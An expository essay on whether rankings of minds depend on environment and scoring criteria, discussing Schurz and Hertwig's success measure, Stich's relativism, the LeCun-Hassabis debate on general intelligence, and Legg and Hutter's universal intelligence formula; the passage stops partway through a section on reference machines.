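# Whether cognitive success depends on environment and criteria, and what follows for comparing minds

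## What cognitive success is measured against

Cognitive success is how well an agent does at a cognitive task such as remembering, planning, predicting or reasoning. An agent here is anything whose cognition someone tests, whether an animal, a person, a group of people or a machine. Comparative psychologists test one species against another. Other psychologists compare people with one another or with the rules of logic, and AI researchers compare their models' scores with human scores. All of them make claims of the form "A does better than B", and people who accept the same test results can still disagree about what such a claim means. Some hold that no ranking of minds stays the same when the environment changes. Others think that one measure can cover all environments, or that the tasks of human life are the right standard.

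The environment is the situation in which the agent acts, including the tasks it meets, the information and tools it has, and the other agents around it. A navigator who plots a good course with a chart may do badly without one, and a chess player's results depend on the opponent. The criterion is the rule that turns behaviour into a score, for example accuracy, consistency, speed, cost or survival. Resources are the time, memory, computation and energy that an agent may use. A ten-minute limit on a test makes time part of the environment, while deducting a point for each minute makes it part of the criterion. Schurz (2014), in *Cognitive success*, notes that psychologists who study simple rules of thumb count against a method the search and computation it requires, whereas philosophers often ask only how well a method reaches true beliefs and avoids false ones.

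"A does better than B" is therefore incomplete, much as "Leeds is closer" is. Others can check the claim once it specifies the environment, the criterion and the resources.

Much of the dispute over human rationality has been about which criterion to use. In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". He asked which cards they needed to turn over to test the rule. The logically correct choice is the vowel and the odd number, but most people leave the odd number alone. Wason concluded that something in the task made people revert to less sophisticated thinking. *Cognitive Success* (Schurz and Hertwig, 2019) recounts how, in the 1990s, Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater judged the same choices by another standard, as a search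 for informative evidence about an uncertain rule. By that standard, the choices look fairly sensible.

Schurz and Hertwig describe a gambler who offers even odds that a fair die will land on six and thinks the opposite bet equally fair. Her beliefs are coherent in the technical sense that they do not commit her to any set of bets that is certain to lose, so she fully meets the criterion of consistency. But she loses her entire fortune, because everybody takes her first bet and nobody takes the opposite one.

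The idea that cognitive success depends on both the mind and its environment goes back at least to the psychologist Egon Brunswik in the 1950s. He asked how reliably an organism's cues indicate what it needs to know, which for any given cue depends on where the organism lives. Herbert Simon later compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors. Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and others built a research programme called ecological rationality on this idea. Their aim, in a line Schurz quotes, was to find "which pairs of mental and environment structures go together". For example, guessing that the more famous of two cities is larger works well where fame follows population, but badly among seaside resorts. Schurz and Hertwig review tournaments in which similarly simple rules of thumb compete with methods that need much more computation.

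### Three claims that are easy to run together

Three claims tend to travel together in discussions of this kind:

- Every score is a score in some environment by some criterion.
- Rankings reverse when the environment or the criterion changes.
- There is no further fact about which of two minds is better.

Every score is relative to an environment and a criterion. This is nearly a truism, because a test has to take place somewhere and be scored by some rule. It does not imply that any ranking reverses when the environment or criterion changes. Running times depend on the surface, the wind and the altitude, but the same runner may still win on grass, sand and tarmac. Each claim that a ranking reverses therefore needs evidence that the order differs between two specific environments or criteria.

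Even when two minds change rank between environments, there may still be a further fact about which is better. Suppose one surgeon is better at routine operations and another at rare ones. A hospital that does almost nothing but routine operations still has a clear reason to hire the first. Someone who believes that one mind really is better than another can answer any reversal in a similar way. They can say that one environment matters more, that a proper average over environments settles the question, or that one test recorded only what the agent did under those conditions (its performance) and failed to bring out what it is able to do (its competence). However many reversals there are, showing that there is no further fact requires a separate argument that every such reply fails, because nothing picks out an environment, a criterion or a set of weights as the right one.

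If one agent did better than another in every environment by every sensible criterion, it would be strange to deny that it had the better mind. So anyone who denies that there is a further fact about which of two minds is better needs to point to cases where the ranking of those two minds reverses when the environment or criterion changes.

### Relative and subjective

None of the three claims makes cognitive success a matter of opinion. A trout's swimming speed depends on how cold the water is and how fast it flows, and out of water the trout has no swimming speed. But its speed in a given stream is still a fact, and anyone who measures it can get it right or wrong.

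Opinion can enter through the choice of criterion. Schurz divides success into an objective component, success in the given environment, and a subjective component, success for assumed goals. Science cannot prove that a person ought to have a particular goal. But once a goal is assumed, whether a certain method is the best means to it is a question of fact.

Schurz also argues that the variety of goals matters less than it seems to. To choose an action well, people have to predict which one will best serve their goals, and this requires predicting the conditions they will act in and the consequences of each action. Better prediction therefore helps almost everybody, whatever their goals, and environmentalists and taxi drivers do not need separate methods of reasoning. He grants one big exception, which is beliefs that do people good whether or not they are true, such as a patient's faith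 in a sleeping pill.

This is a good reason to think that predictive accuracy is not an arbitrary criterion, but it is a weaker basis for ranking minds. Schurz means truths that could be practically relevant, and which truths are relevant varies a great deal. A fishing crew needs to know about tomorrow's wind, while a bond trader needs to know about tomorrow's interest rates. If one forecaster is better on wind and another on rates, the general usefulness of prediction does not determine which is the better forecaster.

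### Schurz and Hertwig's definition

Schurz and Hertwig build their measure on prediction, in a wide sense that includes working out the probable causes of an event and estimating how much good an action will do. They apply it to methods (rules, algorithms, systems of logic), though nothing prevents its use on whole agents. The formula is

cognitive success = ecological validity × applicability.

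Applicability is the share of the intended cases in which a method gives an answer. Ecological validity is the method's average score on the cases it answers. Brunswik applied the term to cues, and it has been extended to prediction methods in general. This sense differs from the more familiar one, in which an experiment has ecological validity if it resembles everyday life.

Each answer's score is the maximum minus a loss that grows with the distance between the prediction and the truth. In their example, a forecast of tomorrow's mean temperature, values can range from −20°C to +40°C, so the maximum score is 60. If the forecast is 14°C and the actual mean is 20°C, the loss is 6 and the score is 54, or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

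If a method gives *n* answers out of *N* intended cases and its scores add up to *S*, its ecological validity is *S*/*n* and its applicability is *n*/*N*. Cognitive success is the product of the two, *S*/*N*. A forecaster who answers 40 questions out of 100 with an average score of 0.9 has a success of 0.36, while one who answers all 100 with an average score of 0.5 has a success of 0.5.

Restricting a method to cases where it does well can raise its validity but lowers its applicability, while letting it guess can raise its applicability at the expense of validity. Deductive logic is the extreme case of this trade-off. Its validity is 1.0, since true premises never lead to a false conclusion, but its applicability is very low outside mathematics, because a useful deduction normally needs a generalisation without exceptions and the empirical world has few of those. Limited resources also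 reduce applicability, because a method gives no answer when it needs more information or computation than the agent has available.

Two features of the definition matter a good deal for comparing minds. The first is how it treats unanswered cases. A case without an answer adds nothing to *S*, so on the common scale that runs from zero upwards, saying "I don't know" never scores better than a wild guess. In medicine, where a confident mistake may do more harm than a referral, the criterion would need negative scores for bad answers, and that could change which method scores highest.

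The other is the phrase "intended cases". Schurz and Hertwig say that a hammer is no worse for being unable to drill holes, and likewise a method is no worse for failing at tasks nobody meant it for. To stop the owner of a method from declaring that it was only ever meant for the easy cases, they require the intended class to come from the purposes of everyone who uses the method. That works well enough for hammers and systems of logic, but a crow has no users. Whoever compares a crow with a child must therefore choose the intended cases for them, and that choice already determines much of the environment.

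### Four systems of reasoning, three winners

Schurz and Hertwig apply the measure to four systems of rules for reasoning with uncertain conditionals, which are statements of the form "if A, then normally B". For example, a reasoner might know that birds can normally fly and normally have wings, each with a probability of 0.95.

System O permits almost nothing beyond restatement, such as the conclusion that birds that are either male or not male can fly. With System P, the reasoner can also conclude that birds with wings can fly, at a guaranteed probability of at least 0.9. System Z adds a default assumption that factors not known to matter make no difference, so the reasoner can conclude that male birds can fly. System QC (for "quasi-classical") treats each conditional as a law without exceptions, so "birds can fly" entails "penguins can fly" even when another premise denies it. Each system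 allows all the inferences of the one before it and more, with a greater risk of error.

Schurz and Thorn (2012), in *Reward versus risk in uncertain inference*, tested the four by computer simulation. The program made up a small world with four yes-or-no variables and random probabilities. It then drew four conditionals at random from those with a probability of at least 0.7 and supplied them as premises. That left up to 460 other conditionals whose probabilities a system might estimate. The scoring rule compares each estimate with a blind guess. Two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 lie one third apart on average, so an estimate that is out by exactly a third scores zero, a perfect one scores 1 (after rescaling), and anything worse than a third scores below zero. Schurz and Hertwig give these results:

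| System | Ecological validity | Applicability | Cognitive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0.92 | 1.0% | 0.009 |
| P | 0.82 | 1.4% | 0.011 |
| Z | 0.47 | 10.5% | 0.049 |
| QC | 0.08 | 22.9% | 0.018 |

O has the highest validity, QC the highest applicability, and Z the highest product of the two. Under the scoring rule, O's validity of 0.92 corresponds to an average error of about 0.03, and QC's 0.08 to an error of about 0.31, which is hardly better than guessing. Z's estimates are off by about 0.18 on average, but Z makes about ten times as many of them as O. Even so, Z earns less than 5% of the score that perfect answers to all 460 questions would earn.

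Schurz and Hertwig report that the result does not depend on the scoring rule. The order by success (Z, then QC, then P, then O) was the same under three other rules. One gives credit for any estimate that does not exceed the true probability, another does the same but penalises estimates that exceed it, and the third computes what a person would expect to win by betting on the system's conclusions.

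Thorn and Schurz (2013) found a less tidy pattern in *A Utility Based Evaluation of Logico-Probabilistic Systems*, which repeated the simulations with one to four premises and with minimum premise probabilities from 0.5 to 0.9999. Z scored higher than QC throughout on both the comparison with guessing and the rule that penalises overshooting. QC fell far below O and P on the overshooting rule, and also on the comparison with guessing once the minimum premise probability rose above 0.75, only a little higher than the 0.7 used for the table. On the betting rule, QC tended to score higher than Z when that minimum was low.

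Thorn and Schurz still prefer Z because the conclusions that QC adds to Z's scored lower on average than estimates made in complete ignorance of the premises, such as one half for every conditional. QC's high totals on the betting rule therefore came from the number of its conclusions. This is a fair reason to prefer Z, but it relies on one more criterion, the quality of each added conclusion.

Z can also lose its lead when the environment changes. Thorn and Schurz (2016), in *Qualitative probabilistic inference under varied entropy levels*, point out that the earlier program tended to generate worlds of moderately high entropy, a measure of irregularity. Four yes-or-no variables give sixteen possible states, and if all of them are equally likely the entropy is 4. If strict laws rule out all but four equally likely states, it drops to 2. For *Ampliative Inference Under Varied Entropy Levels*,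 Thorn and Schurz ran a thousand simulations at each of seven entropy levels, with three premises of at least 0.9 probability. At entropy 3.0, Z's average total on the comparison with guessing, before rescaling, was 5.57 and P's was 1.10. At entropy 1.0, P led by 1.91 to 0.85, presumably because the assumption that unmentioned factors make no difference works poorly in a world full of strong regularities. On the betting rule, however, Z led at every level, including by 5.45 to 2.26 at entropy 1.0.

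So Z is better than P under both rules in irregular worlds, but under only one of them in very regular worlds. These are toy worlds, and Schurz and Hertwig leave the study of natural environments to future work. The examples are enough to show that reversals occur, but not how often they occur between real minds.

### Weights, reversals and dominance

The arithmetic behind such reversals is simple. Let agent A score 90 on one task and 30 on another, and let agent B score 60 and 50. Give the first task a weight *w* and the second the remainder, 1 − *w*. Then

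A's total = 90*w* + 30(1 − *w*) = 30 + 60*w*

B's total = 60*w* + 50(1 − *w*) = 50 + 10*w*

A leads when 30 + 60*w* is greater than 50 + 10*w*, so *w* must be above 0.4. At 0.4 they tie at 54. With equal weights A leads 60 to 55, and with a weight of 0.3 on the first task B leads 53 to 48.

A rank reversal occurs when a change of environment, criterion or weights alters which agent scores higher. A and B reverse rank as *w* passes 0.4, though neither gets better or worse at anything. P and Z reversed rank as entropy fell.

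The weight *w* can represent either how often each task comes up or how much somebody cares about it. In a workshop where three jobs in ten are of the first kind, the frequency weight is 0.3, which anyone can check by counting the jobs, and B is the better hire. If the weight instead represents importance, it belongs to the criterion, and two employers with identical workshops may reasonably choose different values. People can argue for a long time over whether A or B is "really" better if one side has frequency in mind and the other has importance.

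A third agent, C, scores 95 and 55, for a total of 55 + 40*w*. C leads A by 25 − 20*w* and B by 5 + 30*w*, so it leads each by at least 5 at any weight. C therefore dominates both. One agent dominates another when it does at least as well on every task considered and better on some, which means it leads under any positive weights. C's scores are as relative to tasks and criteria as those of A and B, but no choice of weights puts C behind either of them.

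Where dominance holds, nobody has to decide how to weight the scores. But it does not always hold. For example, none of the four systems of reasoning dominates another on validity and applicability, because their order on one is the exact reverse of their order on the other. Dominance also depends on which tasks are included. If someone adds a third task on which C scores 20 and B scores 45, C is still ahead of B on the first two, but the choice between them depends on weights again.

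## The view that no ranking of minds holds across environments

When neither of two agents dominates the other, their ranking depends on the choice of weights. Some philosophers and AI researchers think, for different reasons, that no choice of weights is the right one, and that no ranking of minds therefore holds across environments. Several of their arguments support only the weaker claim that rankings change from one environment to another, which could be true even if there were one correct overall ranking.

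### Stich's relativism

Experiments like Wason's, in which bright people seemed to reason badly, led the philosopher Stephen Stich to ask how they might improve. To answer that, he needed an account of what makes one way of reasoning better than another. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), Stich rejected the two usual answers, that better reasoning produces more justified beliefs and that it produces more true ones. He held that very different ways of reasoning can be equally good, and that the best one for a person depends on that person's goals and circumstances.

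Even when truth is the only criterion, which of two minds does better can depend on their environment. In *Epistemic relativism*, a later encyclopedia entry, Stich imagines two people who suddenly fall victim to a demon that feeds them systematically misleading sights and sounds. One reasons normally and has so far formed mostly true beliefs. The other reasons in a way that most people would call mad and has done much worse. Under the demon, the normal reasoner forms many false beliefs, while the mad one may now do well, because only a lunatic would infer the truth from the demon's evidence.

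Stich considers the demon one small example of a much wider pattern. He suspects that the reliability of a way of forming beliefs depends on whether the society has writing, how its scholars organise themselves, and how far its science and technology have advanced. If so, no cognitive system excels in all historical settings. A successful system may change its surroundings so much that a rival starts to do better, as sometimes happens with technologies. These are conjectures, and apart from the demon the entry gives no worked case in which a change of environment reverses the ranking of two ways of reasoning.

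Stich thinks that within any one environment, a count of true and false beliefs will typically rank one system above another. He uses this to answer the charge that for a relativist "anything goes". The demon argument therefore supports the view that rankings vary with the environment, but it does not rule out an overall ranking. Someone could reply that an average across environments should give very little weight to worlds with demons.

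Another popular criterion leads to relativism more directly. The philosopher Nelson Goodman held that people justify their rules of inference by adjusting the rules and their particular inferences to each other until the two agree. Stich points out that two people who start from different judgements may end with different rules, each justified for the person who holds them. Schurz and Hertwig think this shows what is wrong with Goodman's criterion, and give the example of a reasoner who always expects the opposite of what has happened so far. The method has failed in the past, so the reasoner expects it to succeed in future, and the reasoner's beliefs agree perfectly. If this reasoner meets the criterion, the fact that many others also meet it is weak evidence that no ranking exists.

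Stich's argument from goals goes further, because it questions truth as a criterion. In a summary of his book's argument, Stich (1991) asks readers to imagine a Genie who offers to change how their minds work. One change would give them more justified beliefs, and another would give them more true ones. Stich thinks most people would find neither offer especially tempting once they saw clearly what it involved.

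Stich's reason is that justification and truth each belong to a large family of similar notions, and that people prefer one member because of an accident of culture. According to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that would produce a high ratio of true to false beliefs in "normal" worlds, which are those that fit people's general picture of reality. Choosing different worlds gives a slightly different notion, which Stich writes as JUSTIFIED*.

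Stich treats truth in much the same way. A belief is a state of the brain, and it is true if the usual interpretation pairs it with a state of affairs that obtains. That interpretation pairs the belief that Thales drank water with his drinking H₂O. Another interpretation could pair it with his drinking either H₂O or XYZ, an imaginary substance, and the belief would then be TRUE* if he drank either. Stich sees nothing intrinsically better about true beliefs than about TRUE* ones, and he is sure that some variant of truth would serve people's purposes better. True beliefs sometimes serve those purposes badly, as when a traveller who knows the correct sailing time catches a ferry that sinks. In *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies*, a reply to four critics, Stich (1991) says he really wants to know which decision is most likely to lead to states of affairs that he finds intrinsically valuable.

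The water example cannot reverse a ranking by itself. In a world without XYZ, Thales drank H₂O exactly when he drank H₂O or XYZ, so counting TRUE* beliefs about water gives the same total as counting true ones. *Relativism-pragmatism and the goals of cognition*, another reply to Stich, argues more generally that the various truth-like notions do not compete, because they all stand for the same aim of believing and saying that something is so only if it is so. A truth-like notion that served people better than truth would be harder to dismiss. William Lycan, one of the four critics, described a candidate but argued that natural selection could not have built a creature to track it, because people's lives vary too unpredictably. Stich agreed on this point. L. Jonathan Cohen, another of the four, objected that people may value different possible worlds but "there is only one world to be known".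 Stich suspected that this objection had some merit.

The psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues found that Westerners tended to explain an object's behaviour by rules about its category, while East Asians looked more to its relations with its surroundings. Labinaz (2016), in *Questioning Stephen Stich's Epistemic Pragmatism*, argues that such differences do not show that people reason equally well. He also concludes that Stich's account cannot by itself provide an adequate way of comparing people's reasoning. If each person's reasoning is judged only by what that person values, there may be no common standard for comparing two people with different values. This is the closest Stich comes to showing that no ranking exists, but the argument works only if people's goals have too little in common to supply a shared criterion.

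### What the appeal to prediction leaves

Schurz and Hertwig think that people's goals do have enough in common, because better prediction serves almost all of them. Even a vegetarian and a butcher can agree on the best temperature for roasting meat. They admit that no "ought" follows from this by logic alone, so they add the moral premise that it is generally good to help people attain their goals.

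They also answer the problem of TRUE*. Their measure counts only predictions of events that people can observe and measure, and they say that Stich's problem about what beliefs refer to does not arise for such predictions. If a temperature forecast is six degrees out, the forecaster's beliefs about XYZ do not change the size of the error.

If the reply works, it removes most of the relativity to goals but none of the relativity to environments. Schurz and Hertwig accept that success depends on the task and the environment, and they assume that no method succeeds in all environments. The "no free lunch" theorems also provide formal support for this claim.

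In one of their own examples, two websites offer competing methods for choosing a car, and the better method for men between 20 and 30 is the one that leaves them more satisfied later. Satisfaction is the measure for everyone, but the other method may suit retired couples better, so the ranking can still vary with the user. It also depends on goals, because a buyer's satisfaction depends on what he or she wanted from a car.

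### Fred and George

Stich compares ways of reasoning across settings. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, think it is a mistake to attribute intelligence to an agent apart from its setting. They treat intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully and ask what has that disposition. A battery, a wire or a socket alone is not disposed to light a bulb, but the three connected together are.

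Barack and Jaegle describe three men with Alzheimer's disease. The first wanders through Manhattan and eventually reaches his museum, because the street grid limits how far off course he can get. The second has a notebook of directions and gets there much sooner. The third has lost his phone in the woods and cannot find his way back to his car. The men differ mainly in their surroundings, and Barack and Jaegle conclude that the ability to navigate belongs to a man together with his surroundings.

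Their longest thought experiment compares Fred, a master toolmaker in the Mousterian period of the Stone Age, with George, who pushes buttons that control the manufacture of tool parts in the year 3000. Fred has spent many years as an apprentice and more years experimenting, and he makes the sharpest and most reliable axes of his time. George grew up in an automated city where robots look after him and language models answer his questions. When he stops paying attention at work, the system becomes less efficient but keeps producing parts.

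Fred outdid his rivals, whereas George leads an ordinary middle-class life. But George makes far better tools than Fred, with much less effort. George would also do better on a modern aptitude test, since Fred has probably had no training in reading comprehension or formal mathematics. George would presumably fail a test of foraging and bargaining with Stone Age neighbours.

Raising both men from infancy in George's world may seem fairer. Barack and Jaegle argue that the many readers who would then expect Fred to end up running the company are assuming that the traits behind his success would work anywhere. His trade admitted only members of certain families and demanded years of unquestioning obedience and great manual dexterity. Obedience and dexterity might be worth little in the year 3000, although his tolerance for failure and knack for selling might still help him.

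The story shows that "who is more intelligent?" can mean many different things. It is weaker as evidence of rank reversals, because Barack and Jaegle made up the results. We also learn little about George by comparing the two men's tools, since the machinery would run without him. An experimenter would give both men the same tools and the same weeks of training and see who learned faster.

Barack and Jaegle do not object to such experiments; they deny only that the experiments measure intelligence in general. They say the problem of incommensurability does not arise when the context, task and measure are all fixed. The result may even predict how the agents will do elsewhere, but this has to be checked.

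They illustrate the difficulty of going further with two equally weighted tests. Agent A scores 1.0 on one and 0 on the other, while agent B scores 0.5 on both. A single scale would rate them as equally intelligent, but an employer who needed both kinds of work would not see them as equal. They suggest comparing such agents with a generalised inequality, which compares whole lists of scores. Under its simplest form, dominance, neither agent ranks above the other, because each scores higher on one test.

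But an agent with 0.6 and 0.7 does dominate B. So even if Barack and Jaegle are right that no single ranking covers every agent, context and task, "incommensurable" is too strong a word, because some agents can still rank above others across all the contexts considered.

An AI system that outperformed the smartest human at every task people now do would seem to be a counterexample to this view. Barack and Jaegle answer that the technology needed to build it would also have changed the context in which people live, so a comparison that takes people out of that context is unfair to them. This complaint is fair, but people and the system could still take the same tests in the new context, with the same tools.

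### Chilson and Schwitzgebel's nonlinear model

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject what they call the linear model, the view that all intelligent beings can be placed, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they define it as more general when it covers a broader range of goals and environments.

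Every finite agent fails in most possible environments. People cannot detect electrical fields in water, dodge softballs while hovering in place or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. In the deep sea or inside the Earth's crust, almost all human plans would quickly fail.

To produce a single score, someone would have to divide cognition into types of task, weight each type, measure performance on each and combine the results. The formula might also keep the total low for any agent that did very badly at something important. Each step involves a choice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that if Model X gives an agent an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

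The choice of weights would matter much less if one underlying ability drove performance on everything, because most weightings would produce a similar ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any such ability exists. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people have a set of more specific abilities. They also cite research on animals that do very well at a few things and poorly at many others. Gardner's view is contested, since people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a correlation found in one species may not hold in a machine.

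They concede that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Since they define general intelligence by breadth, it follows that a person has more of it than a chess program on almost any plausible metric. This ranking holds under nearly every sensible choice of weights, even though the person does not dominate the program, which wins at chess.

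Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that a program scores 100 at chess and 0 at everything else, while a person scores 40 at chess and 60 at everything else. If chess has weight *w*, then

program's total = 100*w*

person's total = 40*w* + 60(1 − *w*) = 60 − 20*w*

The program leads only when *w* is above 0.5, which means that chess counts for more than everything else put together.

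Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply that "plausible" here means plausible to humans. If someone counted every chess position as a separate task and the rest of life as a single task, the chess program would rank far above the human, and Barack and Jaegle note that nobody has settled how to count distinct cognitive capacities. But the concession makes sense only if some lists of tasks are worse than others. If some are worse, Model X and Model Y cast doubt on the ranking of two agents only when they rank those two differently, which has to be checked for each pair.

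Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe chatbots as arguably still much narrower than humans, depending on how one divides up tasks and environments. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. They argue that such a mistake does not by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not show that people lack it. A high IQ test score does not show that a system has it, either. Both points follow from the fact that a system's abilities are uneven, and people who believe in an overall ranking of minds can accept them.

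### Are humans general or specialised?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention human limits in passing, but *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) bases its main argument on them. The paper, co-written by Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, argues that human intelligence is specialised and looks general only from a human point of view.

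People who call human intelligence general usually mean either that an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, seeing and thinking abstractly, or that humans can train for any task, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues say that both arguments are circular, because they define generality by what humans do and then find that humans have it. Evolution made people good at what survival required, so walking feels easy to them and chess feels hard, while the reverse is true for computers. On this account, people mistake the range of tasks they can do for the range of all possible tasks because they cannot perceive their blind spots.

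Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. He is not good compared with the best programs, and it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better than he does.

The example shows that what counts as "good" depends on the comparison group. But it also relies on an undisputed ranking, with the best chess programs above Carlsen and Carlsen above almost everyone else. The task and the criterion stay the same, and the ranking does not reverse.

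The blind spots are a better reason for doubt, though mainly about rankings based on lists of tasks. If humans write all the tests, they will leave out things they cannot imagine doing, and adding those tasks might lower humans' rank. But other agents have gaps too, so nobody can say in advance how the missing tasks would change the order. Goldfeder and colleagues still allow for ranking, since they want to judge AI systems by how quickly they learn new tasks and how wide a range they can learn, and some systems will do better than others.

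LeCun had made the same case more bluntly on a podcast, and The Decoder's report *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers the argument that followed in December 2025. He said there is no such thing as general intelligence and that humans are terrible at chess because they lack the memory to search enough moves.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns, but he described human brains as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation for which a step-by-step procedure exists. Given enough time, memory and data, Hassabis argued, such a system could learn anything computable. He was also amazed that brains which evolved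 for hunting and gathering had invented chess, as well as science and the Boeing 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they confused universal intelligence with general intelligence. Universal intelligence is the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments, while general intelligence in Hassabis's sense is the ability to adapt to any computable task, given time and resources. They say humans have neither. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

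Arithmetic supports this point. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 50 yes-or-no inputs covers 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion. Most such rules have no pattern that would allow a description much shorter than a full list of their answers, so no human could learn them.

Much of the disagreement is about resources. With unlimited time and memory, all general-purpose computers can compute the same things, so Hassabis's argument gives no reason to rank a person above a laptop. Both sides agree that limited resources make some specialisation unavoidable. The invention of chess and aircraft is better evidence for Hassabis, because neither existed in the environments in which human brains evolved. It is also some evidence against the claim by Goldfeder and colleagues that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address, though it does not show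 how far human adaptability extends.

The argument from finite resources applies to every physical agent, so it does not show how any two of them compare. One agent may be able to do everything another can, or their abilities may overlap only in part. Goldfeder and colleagues also reject universal intelligence as an aim for AI research, arguing that no system with finite resources could perform strongly across all computable environments. That is a reasonable objection to universal intelligence as a goal, but using it as a scale would require only a way of adding up results across those environments. An agent with a low total could still rank above one with a lower total.

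## The view that one measure can cover all environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Legg and Hutter proposed a scale that adds up an agent's results across every environment a computer could simulate. They wanted to compare humans, dogs, flies, robots and prediction algorithms without favouring the senses, goals or culture of any of them. IQ was unsuitable because it only ranks a person relative to other people, while machines may differ from one another by many orders of magnitude and change as technology advances.

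Legg and Hutter collected experts' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula expresses each part of that phrase mathematically.

### The formula

At each step, the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earns a dollar for each right guess. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good learner will notice and change its guess. Rewards replace instructions, much as treats do in training a dog, so the agent does not need language.

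The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where

- π is the agent, which means a rule that gives its next action (or the probability of each action) after any history of actions, observations and rewards;
- μ is an environment;
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ;
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, in bits;
- Σ adds up the results over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. An environment is computable if a program could calculate the probability of each of its responses.

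The limit on total reward settles how to weigh early rewards against later ones. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) describe an environment that gives one point whenever the agent chooses 1 and nothing when it chooses 0. One agent chooses at random. Another chooses 0 for the first 100 turns, 1 until turn 5,000, and then at random. After 100 turns the random agent has about 50 points and the second has none. They draw level at about turn 200, and by turn 5,000 the second agent leads by 4,900 to about 2,500. Which agent is better therefore depends on when they are compared. Legg and Hutter did not want a separate parameter for patience, so they admit only environments in which the timing of rewards is built in. Environments that give rewards early will favour the random agent, those that give them late will favour the second, and the weights on the environments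 determine which agent scores higher overall.

K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string of symbols. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long string of coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because very few strings can be produced by a program much shorter than the string itself. Legg and Hutter apply this to environments by numbering all the computable ones and taking the complexity of each one's number.

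The measure cannot weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many and the weights have to add up to a finite total. Instead, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The resulting weight is also the probability of producing a particular program by tossing a coin for each bit, which is 1/4 for a two-bit program and 1/64 for a six-bit program.

Simple environments count most because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but test-setters mark 58 wrong.

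Following Occam's razor can lead to disaster in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who points to twenty $10 notes, one after another, and asks "Yes or No?" Each "Yes" earns the note, but a "Yes" in round 13 gets the player shot. A player not intelligent enough to see the pattern might answer "No" and live. Legg and Hutter still count "Yes" as the intelligent answer, since the player had no warning in the first twelve rounds. A measure of intelligence should therefore reward guessing that works well on average, even if it sometimes fails.

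*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The objection matters because these weights express an assumption about which environments an agent should expect before it has seen anything. They don't reflect how often an agent meets each environment or how much anyone cares about success there.

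### An example with three environments

Suppose only three environments existed. The first rewards the agent for pressing "up", the second for alternating between "up" and "down", and the third for winning at chess. Say their complexities are 2, 3 and 6 bits, though the real figures would be much higher. Agent G learns simple patterns but cannot play chess, while agent S is a chess program that does poorly at everything else.

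| Environment | Complexity | Weight | G's expected reward | S's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press "up" | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Alternate | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Chess | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0 | 1.0 |

G's total = 0.8/4 + 0.6/8 + 0/64 = 0.275

S's total = 0.3/4 + 0.3/8 + 1/64 ≈ 0.128

With equal weights, S would average 0.53 and G 0.47. Under the universal measure, G scores more than twice as much as S because its rewards come from simple environments, which the measure weights more heavily.

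Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played chess superbly and did nothing else, below a very basic learner that records which action has brought the best reward after each observation and takes that action 90% of the time. If a description of chess took 1,000 bits, even perfect play would add less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ to Deep Blue's total score. A learner that also remembers its last two actions ranks higher than the basic one because it can master the alternating game. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by simplicity and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

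Legg and Hutter do not know where a human would rank on their measure. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. Legg and Hutter wonder whether some learning algorithms might score about as well as people.

### Who chooses the language?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a reference machine, which is a universal Turing machine (one that can run any program). There are infinitely many such machines, and each amounts to a different programming language.

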